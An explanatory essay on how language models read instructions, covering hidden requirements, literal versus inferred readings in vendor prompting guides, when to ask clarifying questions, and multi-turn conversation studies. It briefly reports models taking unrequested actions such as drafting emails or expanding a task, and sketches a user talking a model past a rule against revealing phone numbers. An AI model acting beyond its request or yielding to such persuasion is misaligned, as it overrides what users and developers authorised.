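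Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the failures very well either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that an automatic wash would require driving the car in, and then recommended walking. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. Perplexity's Sonar correctly recommended driving, but its reason was that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution.

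Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a better explanation in *The Model Says Walk*. They asked seven open-weight models about trips of between 10 metres and 100 kilometres to either a car wash or a coffee shop. As the distance grew, the preference for walking fell in almost the same way for both destinations, but it was lower for the car wash by a roughly constant amount. Six of the models favoured walking to a nearby car wash and switched to driving only at some distance between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. If the models had treated having the car there as a requirement, distance would not have affected their answers about the car wash. They seem to have treated it as one consideration among several, which a short distance could outweigh.

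The researchers also point out that answering "drive" is weak evidence of good reasoning, because a model may favour the safer-looking option. To check, they wrote 100 pairs of everyday choices in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement, such as replacing a couch that is too heavy to carry with a lamp. The table shows how often some of the ten models, and the people who checked the pairs, chose the option that the hidden requirement calls for.

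| | Requirement present | Requirement removed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

A perfect score would be 100% in the first column and zero in the second. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement that applied, but in 18% of trials it acted on one that didn't. The human figures slightly overstate how well people do, because the researchers kept only the pairs on which their raters mostly agreed. Across the 100 pairs, all ten models acted on a requirement that didn't apply more often than they missed one that did, so scoring them only on the versions where the requirement applies would overrate them all.

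Whether current models still fail depends on how close the question is to the famous one and on the text around it. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro got the original question right ten times out of ten early in 2026. Marina Danilevsky, a researcher at IBM, says models have since learned it from online discussions, so it is now useless as a test. Her colleague Chris Hay says the failures came mostly from small models or from models with reasoning switched off. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving in all 100 trials with a short, structured system prompt, but in at most 30% of trials when that same prompt was placed inside a long prompt from a commercial product.

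Models still struggle with related questions. Li and colleagues tested 14 models on a separate set of 142 everyday questions. The models averaged 61.5% when some object had to be present, as the car must be at a car wash, and between 82% and 93% on other kinds of hidden requirement. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, built 1,145 impossible requests padded with irrelevant numbers, such as plans to refuel an electric car at a petrol station. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, spotted the problem and declined to go ahead on 54.8% of them, and GPT-5.5 did so on 45.5%. The researchers deliberately kept questions that a strong model had already got wrong, so these scores are a poor guide to how often such failures happen in ordinary use. None of these tests includes models released since the summer of 2026.

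Wu and colleagues also asked models about the impossible part of a request on its own, without the numbers and the planning task around it. The models could then often state the fact they had ignored. Sometimes models pointed out the problem and then carried out the task anyway, as GLM-5.1 did on 44% of the requests.

### Replacing a default

Forbidding an unwanted default can lead a model to replace it with another. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* describes a model that by default designs web pages and slides with a cream background, serif headings and touches of terracotta. This style suits a restaurant but looks wrong on a hospital's dashboard. Anthropic warns that telling the model "don't use cream" or asking for something "clean and minimal" tends to move it to another fixed palette.

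Anthropic gives no figures and no explanation, but a likely reason is that a prohibition rules out one result without naming another. Suppose a model would choose cream 90% of the time, slate grey 8% of the time, and something else in the remaining 2%. If the ban on cream leaves the other preferences in proportion, slate grey now has a probability of

0.08 / (1 − 0.90) = 0.80

and the user has exchanged one default for another. These numbers are invented, but any strong second preference would produce the same result. A user who wanted variety, or who had a particular blue in mind, has told the model neither of these things.

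Anthropic recommends describing the wanted design in concrete terms, and its sample prompt gives five exact colour codes, a style of typeface and a corner radius. Similarly, for length, it says that examples of suitably concise writing tend to work better than instructions about what to avoid. Concrete descriptions of a design only help users who know what they want. Anthropic suggests that other users have the model propose four different designs, each with a background colour, an accent colour and a typeface, and then build only the one they pick.

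## Literal and inferred readings of an instruction

Models also have to interpret instructions that cover a case but whose wording doesn't quite match what the writer probably wants. Suppose the manager pastes in six notices and types "fix the spelling of 'Tuesady' in the first notice", but the third and fifth notices contain the same mistake. A model that reads the instruction literally corrects only the first notice. A model that infers what she probably wants corrects all three, but may then also wrongly change a resident's name from Smyth to Smith.

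A literal reading can omit something the writer obviously meant, and an inferred reading can add something she didn't want. Let p be the probability that she wanted more than her words say, a the cost to her if the model leaves it out, and b the cost if the model adds something unwanted. The literal reading is the better bet when

p × a < (1 − p) × b, or equivalently p < b / (a + b)

Suppose a user loses one minute if the model follows her instruction literally and leaves "Tuesady" uncorrected, and ten minutes if it goes beyond her instruction and wrongly changes a surname. The model should then go beyond her words only if it is more than about 91% sure that she wants it to. If the times are reversed, about 9% is enough. The model could also ask her, but that takes her time too. Either error does more harm if she doesn't notice it.

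Training makes a model tend towards either literal or inferred readings of instructions, and this tendency can change between versions.

### Claude Opus 4.7

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said the model was substantially better at following instructions, but warned that prompts written for earlier models could give unexpected results. Anthropic explained that earlier models had interpreted instructions loosely or skipped parts of them, whereas Opus 4.7 takes them literally, and it advised users to adjust their prompts.

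Better instruction following can make an old prompt work worse because people write prompts by trial and error. Suppose a developer wants summaries 30% shorter, but her model makes only half of any cut she asks for, so she learns to ask for 60%. A new model that follows the instruction exactly will then cut 60%, twice what she wanted.

The same thing can happen with instructions a user wrote long ago and has forgotten. Anthropic mentions "be brief" and "skip the obvious parts" as standing instructions that Opus 4.7 may follow more precisely. A model following the second one closely could leave out "12 May" as obvious next to "Tuesday". The company also tells users they no longer need to repeat an instruction for emphasis.

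In its guide to the next version, Opus 4.8, Anthropic is more specific about literal reading, writing that the model "does not silently generalize an instruction from one item to another" and doesn't infer requests the user never made. Suppose someone checking a ten-section report types "put the deadlines in a list" while discussing the first section. The model may leave the deadlines in the other nine sections in paragraphs, whereas a colleague would probably have applied the request to the whole report. Anthropic advises stating the scope, for example by adding that the formatting applies to every section.

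How literally the model reads an instruction also depends on a setting called effort, which controls how much work the model puts into a request. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 is particularly literal at lower effort, and that at low and medium effort it limits its work to what the user asked for. A developer who lowers the effort to save money may therefore also make the model read her prompt more literally.

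Anthropic says in *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026) that Opus 4.7 handles ambiguity better than its predecessor and needs less direction. This is compatible with taking instructions literally, since a model can choose sensibly between two readings that the words allow without going beyond either. But Anthropic also advises programmers to put their intent, their constraints and the tests for an acceptable result into the first message, so it evidently doesn't expect the model to infer all of this.

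The company is describing its own models and does not say how often the behaviour occurs. An outside researcher could measure this by giving a model long documents and one formatting instruction, varying only whether the instruction specifies its scope, and counting the sections the model reformats.

### Bugs that the model finds and leaves out

Anthropic's most detailed example concerns code review, in which a model reads a program and reports its bugs. Developers judge such a tool by its precision, the share of its reports that are real bugs, and its recall, the share of the real bugs that it reports. Many review prompts contain a line such as "only report high-severity issues" or "don't nitpick" to spare programmers trivial comments.

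Opus 4.8 may follow such an instruction more faithfully than earlier models did. According to Anthropic, it can investigate the code just as thoroughly, find the bugs, and then leave out those it considers too minor to report. Precision typically rises, but measured recall can fall even though the model has become better at finding bugs.

For example, suppose the test code contains 20 known bugs, 8 serious and 12 minor.

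| Model and prompt | Serious bugs reported | Minor bugs reported | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, "only high-severity" | 7 | 5 | 4 | 75% | 60% |
| Newer model, "only high-severity" | 8 | 0 | 1 | 89% | 40% |
| Newer model, "report everything" | 8 | 9 | 4 | 81% | 85% |

With the same prompt, the newer model reports every serious bug, while the older one misses some. The newer model's recall is still lower, at 40% compared with 60%, because the test also counts the minor bugs that the model was instructed to leave out. A developer who looked only at recall would conclude that the upgrade had made her tool worse.

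The newer model is an improvement if she wanted only serious bugs reported. But if she meant "don't bother me about variable names", it has left out real bugs that she would have liked to fix, and a short, clean report gives her no reason to suspect it. She is also relying on the model's classification of which bugs are serious, and she can't correct it for a bug she never sees.

Anthropic recommends prompting the model to report every issue, with estimates of its severity and the model's confidence, and deciding in a later step which ones to show. For a tool that has to find and filter issues in a single step, the company suggests replacing a word like "important" with a concrete threshold, such as reporting anything that might cause incorrect behaviour, a failed test or a misleading result, and omitting only matters of style and naming.

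Anthropic says the harness, rather than a loss of ability, probably caused the lower recall. It has an interest in this explanation, but anyone with a set of known bugs can check it by running the model on the same code with and without the restriction. If Anthropic is right, the model will report the missing bugs once the restriction is removed.

### Literal about limits, generous with extras

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The company's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* repeats an earlier warning that, if a review prompt asks for only high-severity issues, the model might take this literally and report less. It also warns that Opus 5 can expand a task by adding unrequested steps or by applying its own judgement about what the task should be. The launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, calls the model "thoughtful and proactive", and some of this behaviour may be a less welcome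 form of the same quality.

A model can follow instructions literally and still add work that wasn't requested. "Only report high-severity issues" sets a limit, and a literal reader applies it. "Fix the login bug" sets no limit, so a model that fixes the bug, tidies the surrounding code and adds a settings page has done everything requested without breaking any rule in the instruction.

A model's literalness (how closely it applies the words it is given) is therefore separate from its restraint about scope (how little it adds to them).

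Reading instructions literally and adding less unrequested work were easy to confuse in Anthropic's earlier models because they occurred together. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* reports that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to overengineer, creating extra files and building in flexibility that nobody requested. Opus 4.6 also read instructions more loosely than its successor. Opus 4.8 is more literal and, at least at lower effort, stays closer to the request. Opus 5 is the exception to this pattern, although the only evidence is Anthropic's statement that the model "might" do one thing and "can" do another, with no rates for either.

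Anthropic says Claude Fable 5 follows instructions well enough that one brief instruction can replace a long list of behaviours to avoid. Yet Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* reports that the model occasionally takes actions nobody requested, such as drafting an email or making backup copies of a project's code. Many users would welcome a backup they hadn't requested.

The company offers developers a sample instruction for Opus 5, under which the model should deliver what the user asked for "at the scope intended", make routine decisions itself, and ask only when different readings would lead to materially different work. If the model sees a better approach, it should mention this in a sentence and carry on with the original task. The instruction mainly stops the model from changing the task without telling anyone, but the model still has to infer the intended scope.

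OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* similarly claims that the model follows instructions more closely and drifts less from what users intend, but warns that it may write more code than a minimal design calls for. Its sample prompt tells the model to implement "EXACTLY and ONLY what the user requests", with no extra features and no invented colours or animations. On longer tasks, the guide says the model should point out any new work it notices as optional.

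The guide's advice on ambiguity depends on the kind of work. When building an interface, the model should choose the simplest valid reading. When answering an unclear question, it should either ask up to three precise questions or present two or three readings with their assumptions labelled. When researching on the web, it should ask no questions and cover every plausible intent.

The advice makes sense if b, the harm from an unwanted addition, differs between these jobs. A reader can skip an unneeded paragraph of a research report in seconds, but someone has to test and maintain an unneeded button for years.

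### "Can you…?"

People often phrase requests as questions. Anthropic's general guide notes that when a user says "can you suggest some changes", Claude sometimes only suggests them, even if the user wanted it to make them. The company advises saying "change this function" instead. Similarly, someone who types only "create an analytics dashboard" may not get extras, and should ask for a full set of features if she wants one.

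Anthropic also gives developers two sample system prompts with opposite effects. One tells the model to make changes by default and to infer the most useful likely action when the user's intent is unclear. The other tells it to respond to unclear intent with information and recommendations and to edit files only when the user explicitly asks.

OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 as reading prompts "in a literal and thorough manner", and its *Using GPT-5.5* advises developers to define what counts as success and when the model should stop. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely to ask questions where earlier models would have made assumptions. *Using GPT-6* therefore includes a prompt for developers who want the model to take more initiative. The prompt tells the model to treat "can you…", "I want to…" and "help me…" as instructions to do the work.

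For Fable 5, Anthropic suggests nearly the opposite. If the user is describing a problem, asking a question or thinking out loud, the model should report its findings and stop. Suppose the manager writes "I want to sort out the residents' email list. Can you see what's wrong with it?" The model might well remove the duplicate addresses under OpenAI's prompt, but under Anthropic's it should only list them.

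Each of these prompts corrects the habits of one model and is not a general account of what "can you" means. Developers therefore cannot safely move such an instruction from one model to another, because a prompt that pushes a hesitant model to act could make a proactive one act far too readily.

OpenAI's later guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, still reports that the Astra model may propose a next step and wait when the user's intent is unclear. One of its sample prompts limits the harm from a wrong guess by telling the model to make "reasonable, reversible assumptions" within the task and to state them.

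### Letter and spirit

These guides advise developers, while OpenAI's Model Spec sets out a general policy on interpretation. When instructions from different sources conflict, OpenAI wants the model to prioritize both the letter and the spirit of the instruction with higher authority.

Suppose the developer of the manager's app has written "never reveal residents' phone numbers" in the system prompt, and a user asks for a number with its digits reversed. A model that read the rule literally might comply, because the reversed digits are not the number, though the spirit of the rule clearly forbids it. But a model that considered only the spirit could be persuaded to reveal a number by a user who said a pipe had burst and argued that the developer would make an exception. Requiring the model to follow both the letter and the spirit of the rule prevents both workarounds, but the model will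 sometimes refuse when a pipe really has burst.

When a model acts on its own, OpenAI expects it to infer missing details about how to do the task while carefully controlling side effects. Anthropic's scope instruction for Opus 5 similarly leaves routine decisions to the model but tells it not to take actions clearly beyond the request.

In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, which discusses an earlier version of the Spec, the blogger thezvi agrees that the system cannot work well unless models follow the spirit of rules and respond to implicit requests. The post's concern is that as models become more capable, they can reason from the purpose of a rule to conclusions its writers never considered, much as the robots do in Isaac Asimov's fiction. thezvi thinks that "do what I mean" helps, and that language models are good at it, but doubts that it ultimately solves this problem.

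Any inferred reading is only as good as the model's idea of what the person wants, and a more capable model can do more harm by acting on a wrong idea before anyone stops it. Reading instructions literally offers limited protection, because a model can also do serious damage by following a badly worded instruction exactly.

### Pipelines and ordinary users

Anthropic says literal reading generally works better in software with carefully tuned prompts, such as programs that extract data from documents. Suppose a company uses a model to copy due dates from invoices, some of which don't have one. A model that infers the missing dates from the usual thirty-day terms will often be right, but it puts guesses into the company's records, where nobody can tell them from facts. In its GPT-5.2 guide, OpenAI tells developers to have the model leave such fields empty.

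The developer of this program can also easily correct a literal model's omissions. She can run her prompt on a few hundred old invoices, notice that the model ignores dates written as "net 30", and add a line about them. She only has to write that line once, because it applies to every later invoice until she changes models.

The manager with her notices, by contrast, writes a prompt, uses the result and moves on. She has no test set, and she won't read a guide that tells her to state the scope of her instructions. People also leave things out even when they try to be complete, as the chat experiment with the 34% figure showed. For her, p is often high and a second attempt is a nuisance, so a model that infers what she left out will usually serve her better.

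Even a model that follows instructions literally has to infer a great deal on a long task. In Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5*, an experienced user explains that whenever the plan doesn't cover something, the model has to act on its best guess of what the user wants. This happens more often as the model does more work, and some of the gaps appear only when the work is well under way.

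Some independent evidence on such guesses comes from the paired everyday choices that Li and colleagues wrote, on which models more often inferred too much than too little. But those pairs concern unstated facts about the world. They don't show whether a model will extend a formatting instruction to the next section or add features to a program, since a model could be good at one kind of guess and bad at the other.

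A user can make inference safer by giving the reason for a request. Anthropic's example replaces "NEVER use ellipses" with an explanation that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and won't know how to pronounce them. A literal model given only the rule may still use emoji, but a model given the reason has less need to guess at the purpose and can work out that emoji might cause the same trouble. For Fable 5, the company suggests stating the larger task, whom it is for and what the result will allow them to do. The manager could write, "This is for a noticeboard that people read on their way out, and last time half of them missed the day." A model that uses this information is much less likely to drop "12 May", even though it hasn't been told to keep the date.

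## Asking, assuming and correcting over several turns

A model that can't tell what the manager wants should ask her only if guessing would cost her more, on average, than the question does. Let p now be the chance that the model's best guess is right, L the cost to her of a wrong guess, and c the cost of a question. If the model acts on its guess, she loses (1 − p) × L on average. If it asks and her answer settles the matter, she loses c. The model should therefore ask when

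(1 − p) × L > c

Suppose p is 0.7 and a question takes five minutes of her time, including the time she needs to get back to what she was doing. If a wrong guess would waste an hour, the expected loss from guessing is 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes, so the model should ask. If a wrong guess would waste only ten minutes, the expected loss is 3 minutes, so the model should guess. The two options break even when L is about 17 minutes.

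The manager can throw away a jokey draft in seconds, so L is tiny and the model may as well guess. If she has asked the assistant to email the notice to every resident, L is much larger, because she can't take the email back. Suppose she would have to spend three hours apologizing for a wrong email. The model should then ask unless it is more than 97% sure of its guess.

*LHAW* states the same rule in words and divides c into three parts: the interruption, the delay while work waits for an answer, and the trust a user loses in an assistant that asks too much. The study measures how much questions help but doesn't assign a value to c.

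A user or developer can tell the model roughly how large L and c are, but the model has to estimate p itself. It may do this badly, since models often settle on one reading of a request that allows several. If the model in the hour-long example estimates p at 0.95 when it is really 0.7, it calculates an expected loss of only 3 minutes from guessing and doesn't ask. The manager then loses 18 minutes on average, when a question would have taken five.

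The rule also assumes that the question gets a useful answer. If the answer settles the matter only with probability q, the model should ask when q × (1 − p) × L > c. If q is 0.25, the 18 minutes fall to 4.5, and the question is no longer worth asking.

### How often models ask

In *A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models*, Gupta gave four models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic 400 prompts that were underspecified, ambiguous, contradictory or nonsensical. Each model received every prompt once under each of two system prompts, one of which told it to seek clarification. A rule-based classifier counted a response as over-compliant if it gave substantive content where the prompt called for a question, a refusal or a deferral. The models' over-compliance rates ranged from 58.0% to 98.8%, and the instruction to seek clarification lowered the rate only for GPT-4.1-mini.

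The study originally reported that Claude Haiku 4.5, unlike the other models, went into a run of refusals on ambiguous prompts. A revised analysis withdrew this finding because the refusals resulted from putting the prompts one after another into the same conversation. Over-compliance was still pervasive when the test was redone with a separate session for each prompt, three repetitions and more human checking.

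A test with only defective prompts can't detect whether a model asks unnecessary questions, since a model that responded to every prompt with a question would do very well on it. The test's rates also give harmless and dangerous guesses equal weight.

LHAW comes closer to the decision rule because it checks whether the missing information matters. The researchers took long tasks from three benchmarks, had a language model divide each description into pieces of information, and deleted one or two pieces. They then ran agents (models that carry out a task through a series of actions) on the shortened descriptions. Of the 285 shortened descriptions in the final set, the agents always failed on 121, had mixed results on 94, and reliably worked out the missing information on 70.

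The agents could question a simulated user, a language model that had the deleted details and answered only questions about them. The table shows the share of runs in which each agent asked at least one question.

| Model | Tool use (MCP-Atlas) | Simulated office work (TheAgentCompany) | Software repair (SWE-Bench Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
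| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

An ideal agent would not score 100%, because some gaps were harmless. In the software tasks, 31 of the 100 descriptions lacked something essential, and 35 lacked nothing that mattered. Three of the models asked too rarely even by that standard, and GPT-5.2 probably asked too often. How often a model asks can also vary a lot with the kind of work. Sonnet 4.5 asked in most of its office runs and almost never about code, perhaps because an agent can look for missing details in the code itself.

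Asking usually helped. LHAW counts a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds. On the tool-use tasks, Opus 4.5 solved 47% without questions, 78% with them, and 100% with the full description. On the software tasks, asking raised GPT-5.2 from 69% to 91%, slightly above its 88% with the full descriptions. But Sonnet 4.5 solved 79% of the software tasks without asking and gained nothing from being able to ask. How much asking helps therefore depends a good deal on what the model can find out for itself.

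GPT-5.2 was thorough, but on the tool-use tasks it gained less than half as much per question as any of the other models. A language model reviewed the runs that contained questions. It found that GPT-5.2 had asked needless questions in 38% of its reviewed runs, and that Gemini 3 Flash had asked too little in 31% of its reviewed runs. The most common fault overall was packing several questions into one.

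LHAW also found that agents often made a confident wrong assumption when a vague phrase such as "the file" replaced a detail, but sometimes noticed the gap when the detail was deleted. An instruction with a vague phrase, such as "send it to the file", still looks complete, unlike "send it to". This complicates the idea that people and models notice ambiguity more easily than omission.

In another test, the researchers varied what they told Sonnet 4.5 about the user's time. Over 300 runs with no such note, it asked 186 questions, which raised its score for partial progress by 23.3 points. When the system prompt described a very busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. When the prompt described a supervisor waiting in a live session to answer, it asked 266 and gained 25.6. Compared with the runs without a note,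 asking the executive 62 fewer questions reduced the gain by 6.6 points, while asking the supervisor 80 more increased it by only 2.3. The model evidently adjusts how much it asks when told about the user's time, and it gave up the less useful questions first. This is more encouraging than Gupta's result, though the two studies used different models and differently worded instructions.

*Ambig-SWE* (2025), by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, tests coding agents on bug reports from which the researchers had removed details. The agents had trouble telling complete reports from incomplete ones, but they did considerably better once a simulated user gave them the missing details. In both studies, the models seem to struggle most with recognising that p is low.

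### Training a model to ask

Ordinary preference training may be one reason models guess instead of asking. A rater comparing two replies to "make this notice shorter and friendlier" will probably prefer a finished notice to the question "Do you mean warmer or funnier?", because the notice looks more helpful and the rater never sees what happens next.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, base the preference between candidate replies on the final answers they lead to. They use ambiguous questions to which different people expect different answers. When a reply is a clarifying question, a simulated user answers it according to one reading of the original question, the model gives its final answer, and the procedure compares this with the answer that user wanted. The procedure repeats this for the other readings and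 averages the results. It also compares a direct answer with the answer wanted under each reading and averages those results. Training then favours the reply with the better average.

Suppose 60% of people who ask for a friendlier notice want it warmer and 40% want it funnier. A warm notice satisfies only the first group. Asking which they want and then writing it could satisfy everyone, so asking is better even though the first reply contains no notice. If 95% wanted it warmer, asking would gain only five percentage points, and any reasonable penalty for the extra turn would make the direct answer better. The researchers also trained models to decide when to ask and when to answer directly.

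The quality of the simulated conversations limits how good the labels can be. A simulated user always gives a reply that fits the question and states a clear preference, so q is close to 1. The manager, by contrast, might not have thought about whether she wants jokes until she sees one.

### Too many questions

OpenAI designed GPT-6 Astra to ask the user a question when the answer could materially change the result, and warns that this can make the model stop too soon. OpenAI gives no rates, so outsiders can't tell how often Astra stops too soon or whether it asks more often than GPT-5.2 did in LHAW.

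Besides the prompt about "can you…" requests, the company's guide has others that roughly follow the decision rule. Under one, the model should work towards the user's goal without asking, unless an action is "clearly destructive or irreversible", where L is large. Under another, it should finish all the authorised work before asking anything, so that the user's approval is the last step before it publishes a site or writes to an outside application. In the manager's case, the assistant would write the notice, draw up the list of recipients, and ask only before sending.

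She can answer that question faster than an abstract one about tone because she has the email in front of her. This approach works less well if the model has misunderstood the whole task, because she only finds out after it has done all the work. That hardly matters for a short notice, but for a week's worth of programming, one question at the start could prevent a lot of wasted work.

Astra also tends to ask questions while it keeps working, which removes most of the delay from c but not the interruption. OpenAI advises developers who want fewer such questions to adjust Astra's prompts. Users can also send corrections while the model is working, through a feature OpenAI calls mid-turn steering. This lets a user who is watching stop a wrong guess early, which lowers L.

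Developers often give a model files of standing guidance. If the guidance in one of them is unclear or conflicting, Astra can stop early for reasons unrelated to the user's request. OpenAI suggests telling the model that the user's instructions take precedence over these files, and having it name the file and quote the line that made it stop. The developer can then fix that line, which is better than telling the model to ask fewer questions overall.

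The same set of prompts includes an instruction not to add unsolicited warnings or approval steps for hypothetical risks. A developer who copies this instruction into an app that can email residents should keep the exception for irreversible actions next to it.

### When the details arrive one at a time

Often the model asks no questions, and the user corrects its drafts instead. The manager reads the first draft and types "keep the date", then "less jokey", then "it has to fit on half a page". By her fourth message, she has said everything that a complete first instruction would have included.

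*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* measures the effect of this. The researchers divided each of about 600 complete instructions into small pieces. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and solving maths problems. The first piece gave the general aim. A simulated user then revealed at most one more piece per message, choosing whichever suited the conversation, so a model that asked a good question could get the relevant detail. The researchers ran every instruction ten times on each of 15 models, for more than 200,000 conversations.

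Scores were 39% lower on average when the details arrived over several messages than when the whole instruction was given at once. To check whether rewording had caused the drop, the researchers put all the pieces into a single message as a list, and the models kept 95.1% of their original performance. On the database tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 93.0 with the original instruction, 86.5 with the list, and 46.0 when the same details arrived over several messages. Scores dropped even though the scoring favoured the long conversations. According to the conference version of the paper, a model could attempt an answer at every turn and got credit for its best one.

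Most of the loss was in reliability. For each instruction, the researchers compared a model's best runs (the 90th percentile) with its worst (the 10th). The best runs were only 16% worse than with a complete instruction, but the gap between best and worst more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. The models could often still do the task, but they were much less likely to do it in any one conversation. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness in the output, to zero did not solve the problem, because a one-word difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

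The paper attributes much of the fall to early assumptions. The models tended to attempt a complete answer before they had all the details, guessed the rest, and then built on those attempts when the details arrived. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and neglected those in between. The two reasoning models did no better than the rest. Their replies were 33% longer on average, and longer replies contained more assumptions, which a model could later confuse with what the user had said.

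Repeating the details at the end helped only partly, as we would expect if early replies lower the score. GPT-4o averaged 59.1 over four of the tasks when it received the details piecemeal. A final message that restated all of them raised this to 76.6, but the same list in a fresh conversation scored 90.9. The final message contained everything the model needed, so the remaining 14-point gap seems to come from the earlier conversation.

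Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested this explanation more directly. In finished conversations, they kept the user's messages, replaced all the model's replies except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last reply again. Across 2,973 conversations with five models, scores rose by 2.7 points on a 100-point scale. On a smaller sample, the gain was about 7 points, and it was practically the same when the researchers repeated "Acknowledged" to match the length of each original reply. The improvement therefore came from removing what the model had said, not from shortening the conversation.

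An average gain of 2.7 points is small, so the model's earlier replies can't be the whole explanation. Deleting them also removes anything useful they contained. If the manager had answered "the second one" to a list of suggested greetings, her message would make no sense without the list.

The team then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone clearly worse than the single-message version. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result, though most individual replacements changed nothing. The method is probably less effective than these figures suggest, because the researchers chose conversations with poor results, which had more room to improve than to get worse, and tried about six replacements in each. A user mid-conversation also can't know which reply to remove.

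Newer models have improved only a little on those in the original experiment. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* covers a retest by the same group, published in early 2026, in which the drop in accuracy shrank from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming. Li, Li and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5 and older ones such as GPT-4o. At least 977 of the 2,989 combinations of model and instruction went clearly worse when the details arrived over several turns. The size of the loss depended on both the model and the task, and doing better on complete instructions did not make a model more robust in conversation.

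All these tests use simulated users who reveal one detail at a time and never change their minds. Philippe Laban, who led the original study, suspects that real users would see larger losses because they do. But in most of the tasks, one new detail can change the whole answer. When GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini translated a document a couple of sentences at a time, they showed no loss, because each new message left the earlier translation intact. The manager's corrections fall between these cases, since restoring the date changes one phrase, but fitting the notice on half a page may mean rewriting all of it.

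### How people repair a conversation

In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 249,834 real conversations on Claude's website from April and May 2026. They found friction in 49.7% of the conversations, defining it broadly as anything that slows a user's progress towards a goal.

In 19.4% of the conversations with friction, the user alone caused it, nearly always by underspecifying the request. The model alone caused it in 38.6%, mostly through limited abilities and less often by making up facts. In the other 42.0%, the user left something out and the model misinterpreted the request. Underspecified requests therefore contributed to about 61% of the conversations with friction, or roughly 30% of all conversations.

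Users did something active about the problem in 78.7% of cases. The most common response was a direct repair, such as correcting the model or supplying what was missing, which appeared in 49.7% of conversations with friction. Another 22.3% involved rewording the request. The researchers counted friction as productive if it led to clarification, refinement or learning. By that measure, 61.8% of direct repairs ended productively, as did 67.1% of attempts to find out where the misunderstanding lay, for example by asking a clarifying question. Some narrower strategies did even better:

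- Challenging the model's reasoning: 81.5%
- Asking for a simpler output: 80.3%
- Correcting a factual error: 76.8%

Rewording the request without changing its substance worked less well, and 19.8% of such attempts were clearly unproductive. One would expect this if the usual problem is a missing requirement. Replacing "friendlier" with "make it nice and friendly" gives the model no new information about the date, whereas "you left out 12 May" identifies the error and supplies the requirement.

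These comparisons don't show that the strategy caused the result, because people who can challenge a model's reasoning already know a fair amount about the subject, while those who only reword a request may have no idea what went wrong.

The categories are also uncertain. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026), a Claude model answered the researchers' questions about each conversation, and the researchers saw only the resulting categories and percentages. A badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and nobody could read the conversations to check. Shao and colleagues tested each question on ten public conversations and revised the wording until the model agreed with their own labels on all ten. That is a small sample, and Anthropic says some questions that worked on the public conversations went wrong on the real ones. The exact split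 of 19.4% and 38.6% is therefore less certain than the broad finding that omissions and misreadings often occur together.

People put more effort into conversations where a mistake would matter more. Conversations about high-stakes work, such as contracts, averaged 12.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for tasks without lasting consequences, but the requests were only about a fifth more precise. Users seem to deal with high stakes mainly by continuing the conversation, yet models were least reliable in multi-turn conversations in the simulated tests.

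*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* recommends starting again when a conversation has gone wrong. The user can ask the model to consolidate everything she has told it, then paste the result into a new chat. The Stanford data can't show how well this works, because only 0.8% of conversations with friction contained a restart and the method missed anyone who opened a new chat. The results with complete instructions suggest that restarting should help, provided the manager reads the summary before she pastes it. If the model has listed "light-hearted tone" among her requirements because its own first draft was full of jokes, pasting the summary unread will carry that mistake into the new chat.

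## Measuring overshoot, undershoot and side effects

Chang and colleagues treat a rewrite as a movement from one point to another, rather than scoring it pass or fail. This lets them measure both miscalibration and side effects.

### Distance from the goal

A program scores a text on several attributes, each from 0 to 1. With two attributes, such as reading difficulty and formality, the scores are the text's coordinates on a plane. The source is the point for the original text, the goal is the point for the text the user wants, and the output is the point for the model's rewrite. The steering error is the straight-line distance between the goal and the output.

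This error has two parts. One lies along the line from source to goal, and arises when the model goes too far or not far enough. The other lies at right angles to that line, and arises when the text drifts off course. Chang and colleagues divide the first part by the distance the user requested, and the second by the distance the text actually moved:

miscalibration = error along the line / distance from source to goal

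side-effect share = error at right angles to the line / distance from source to output

Suppose a text scores 0.3 for both reading difficulty and formality. The user wants difficulty raised to 0.6 and formality unchanged. The model returns a text that scores 0.5 for both.

- The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.22.
- The miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.3 ≈ 0.33, because the model stopped a third of the way short.
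- The text moved √(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.28 in all, so the side-effect share is 0.2 / 0.28 ≈ 0.71.

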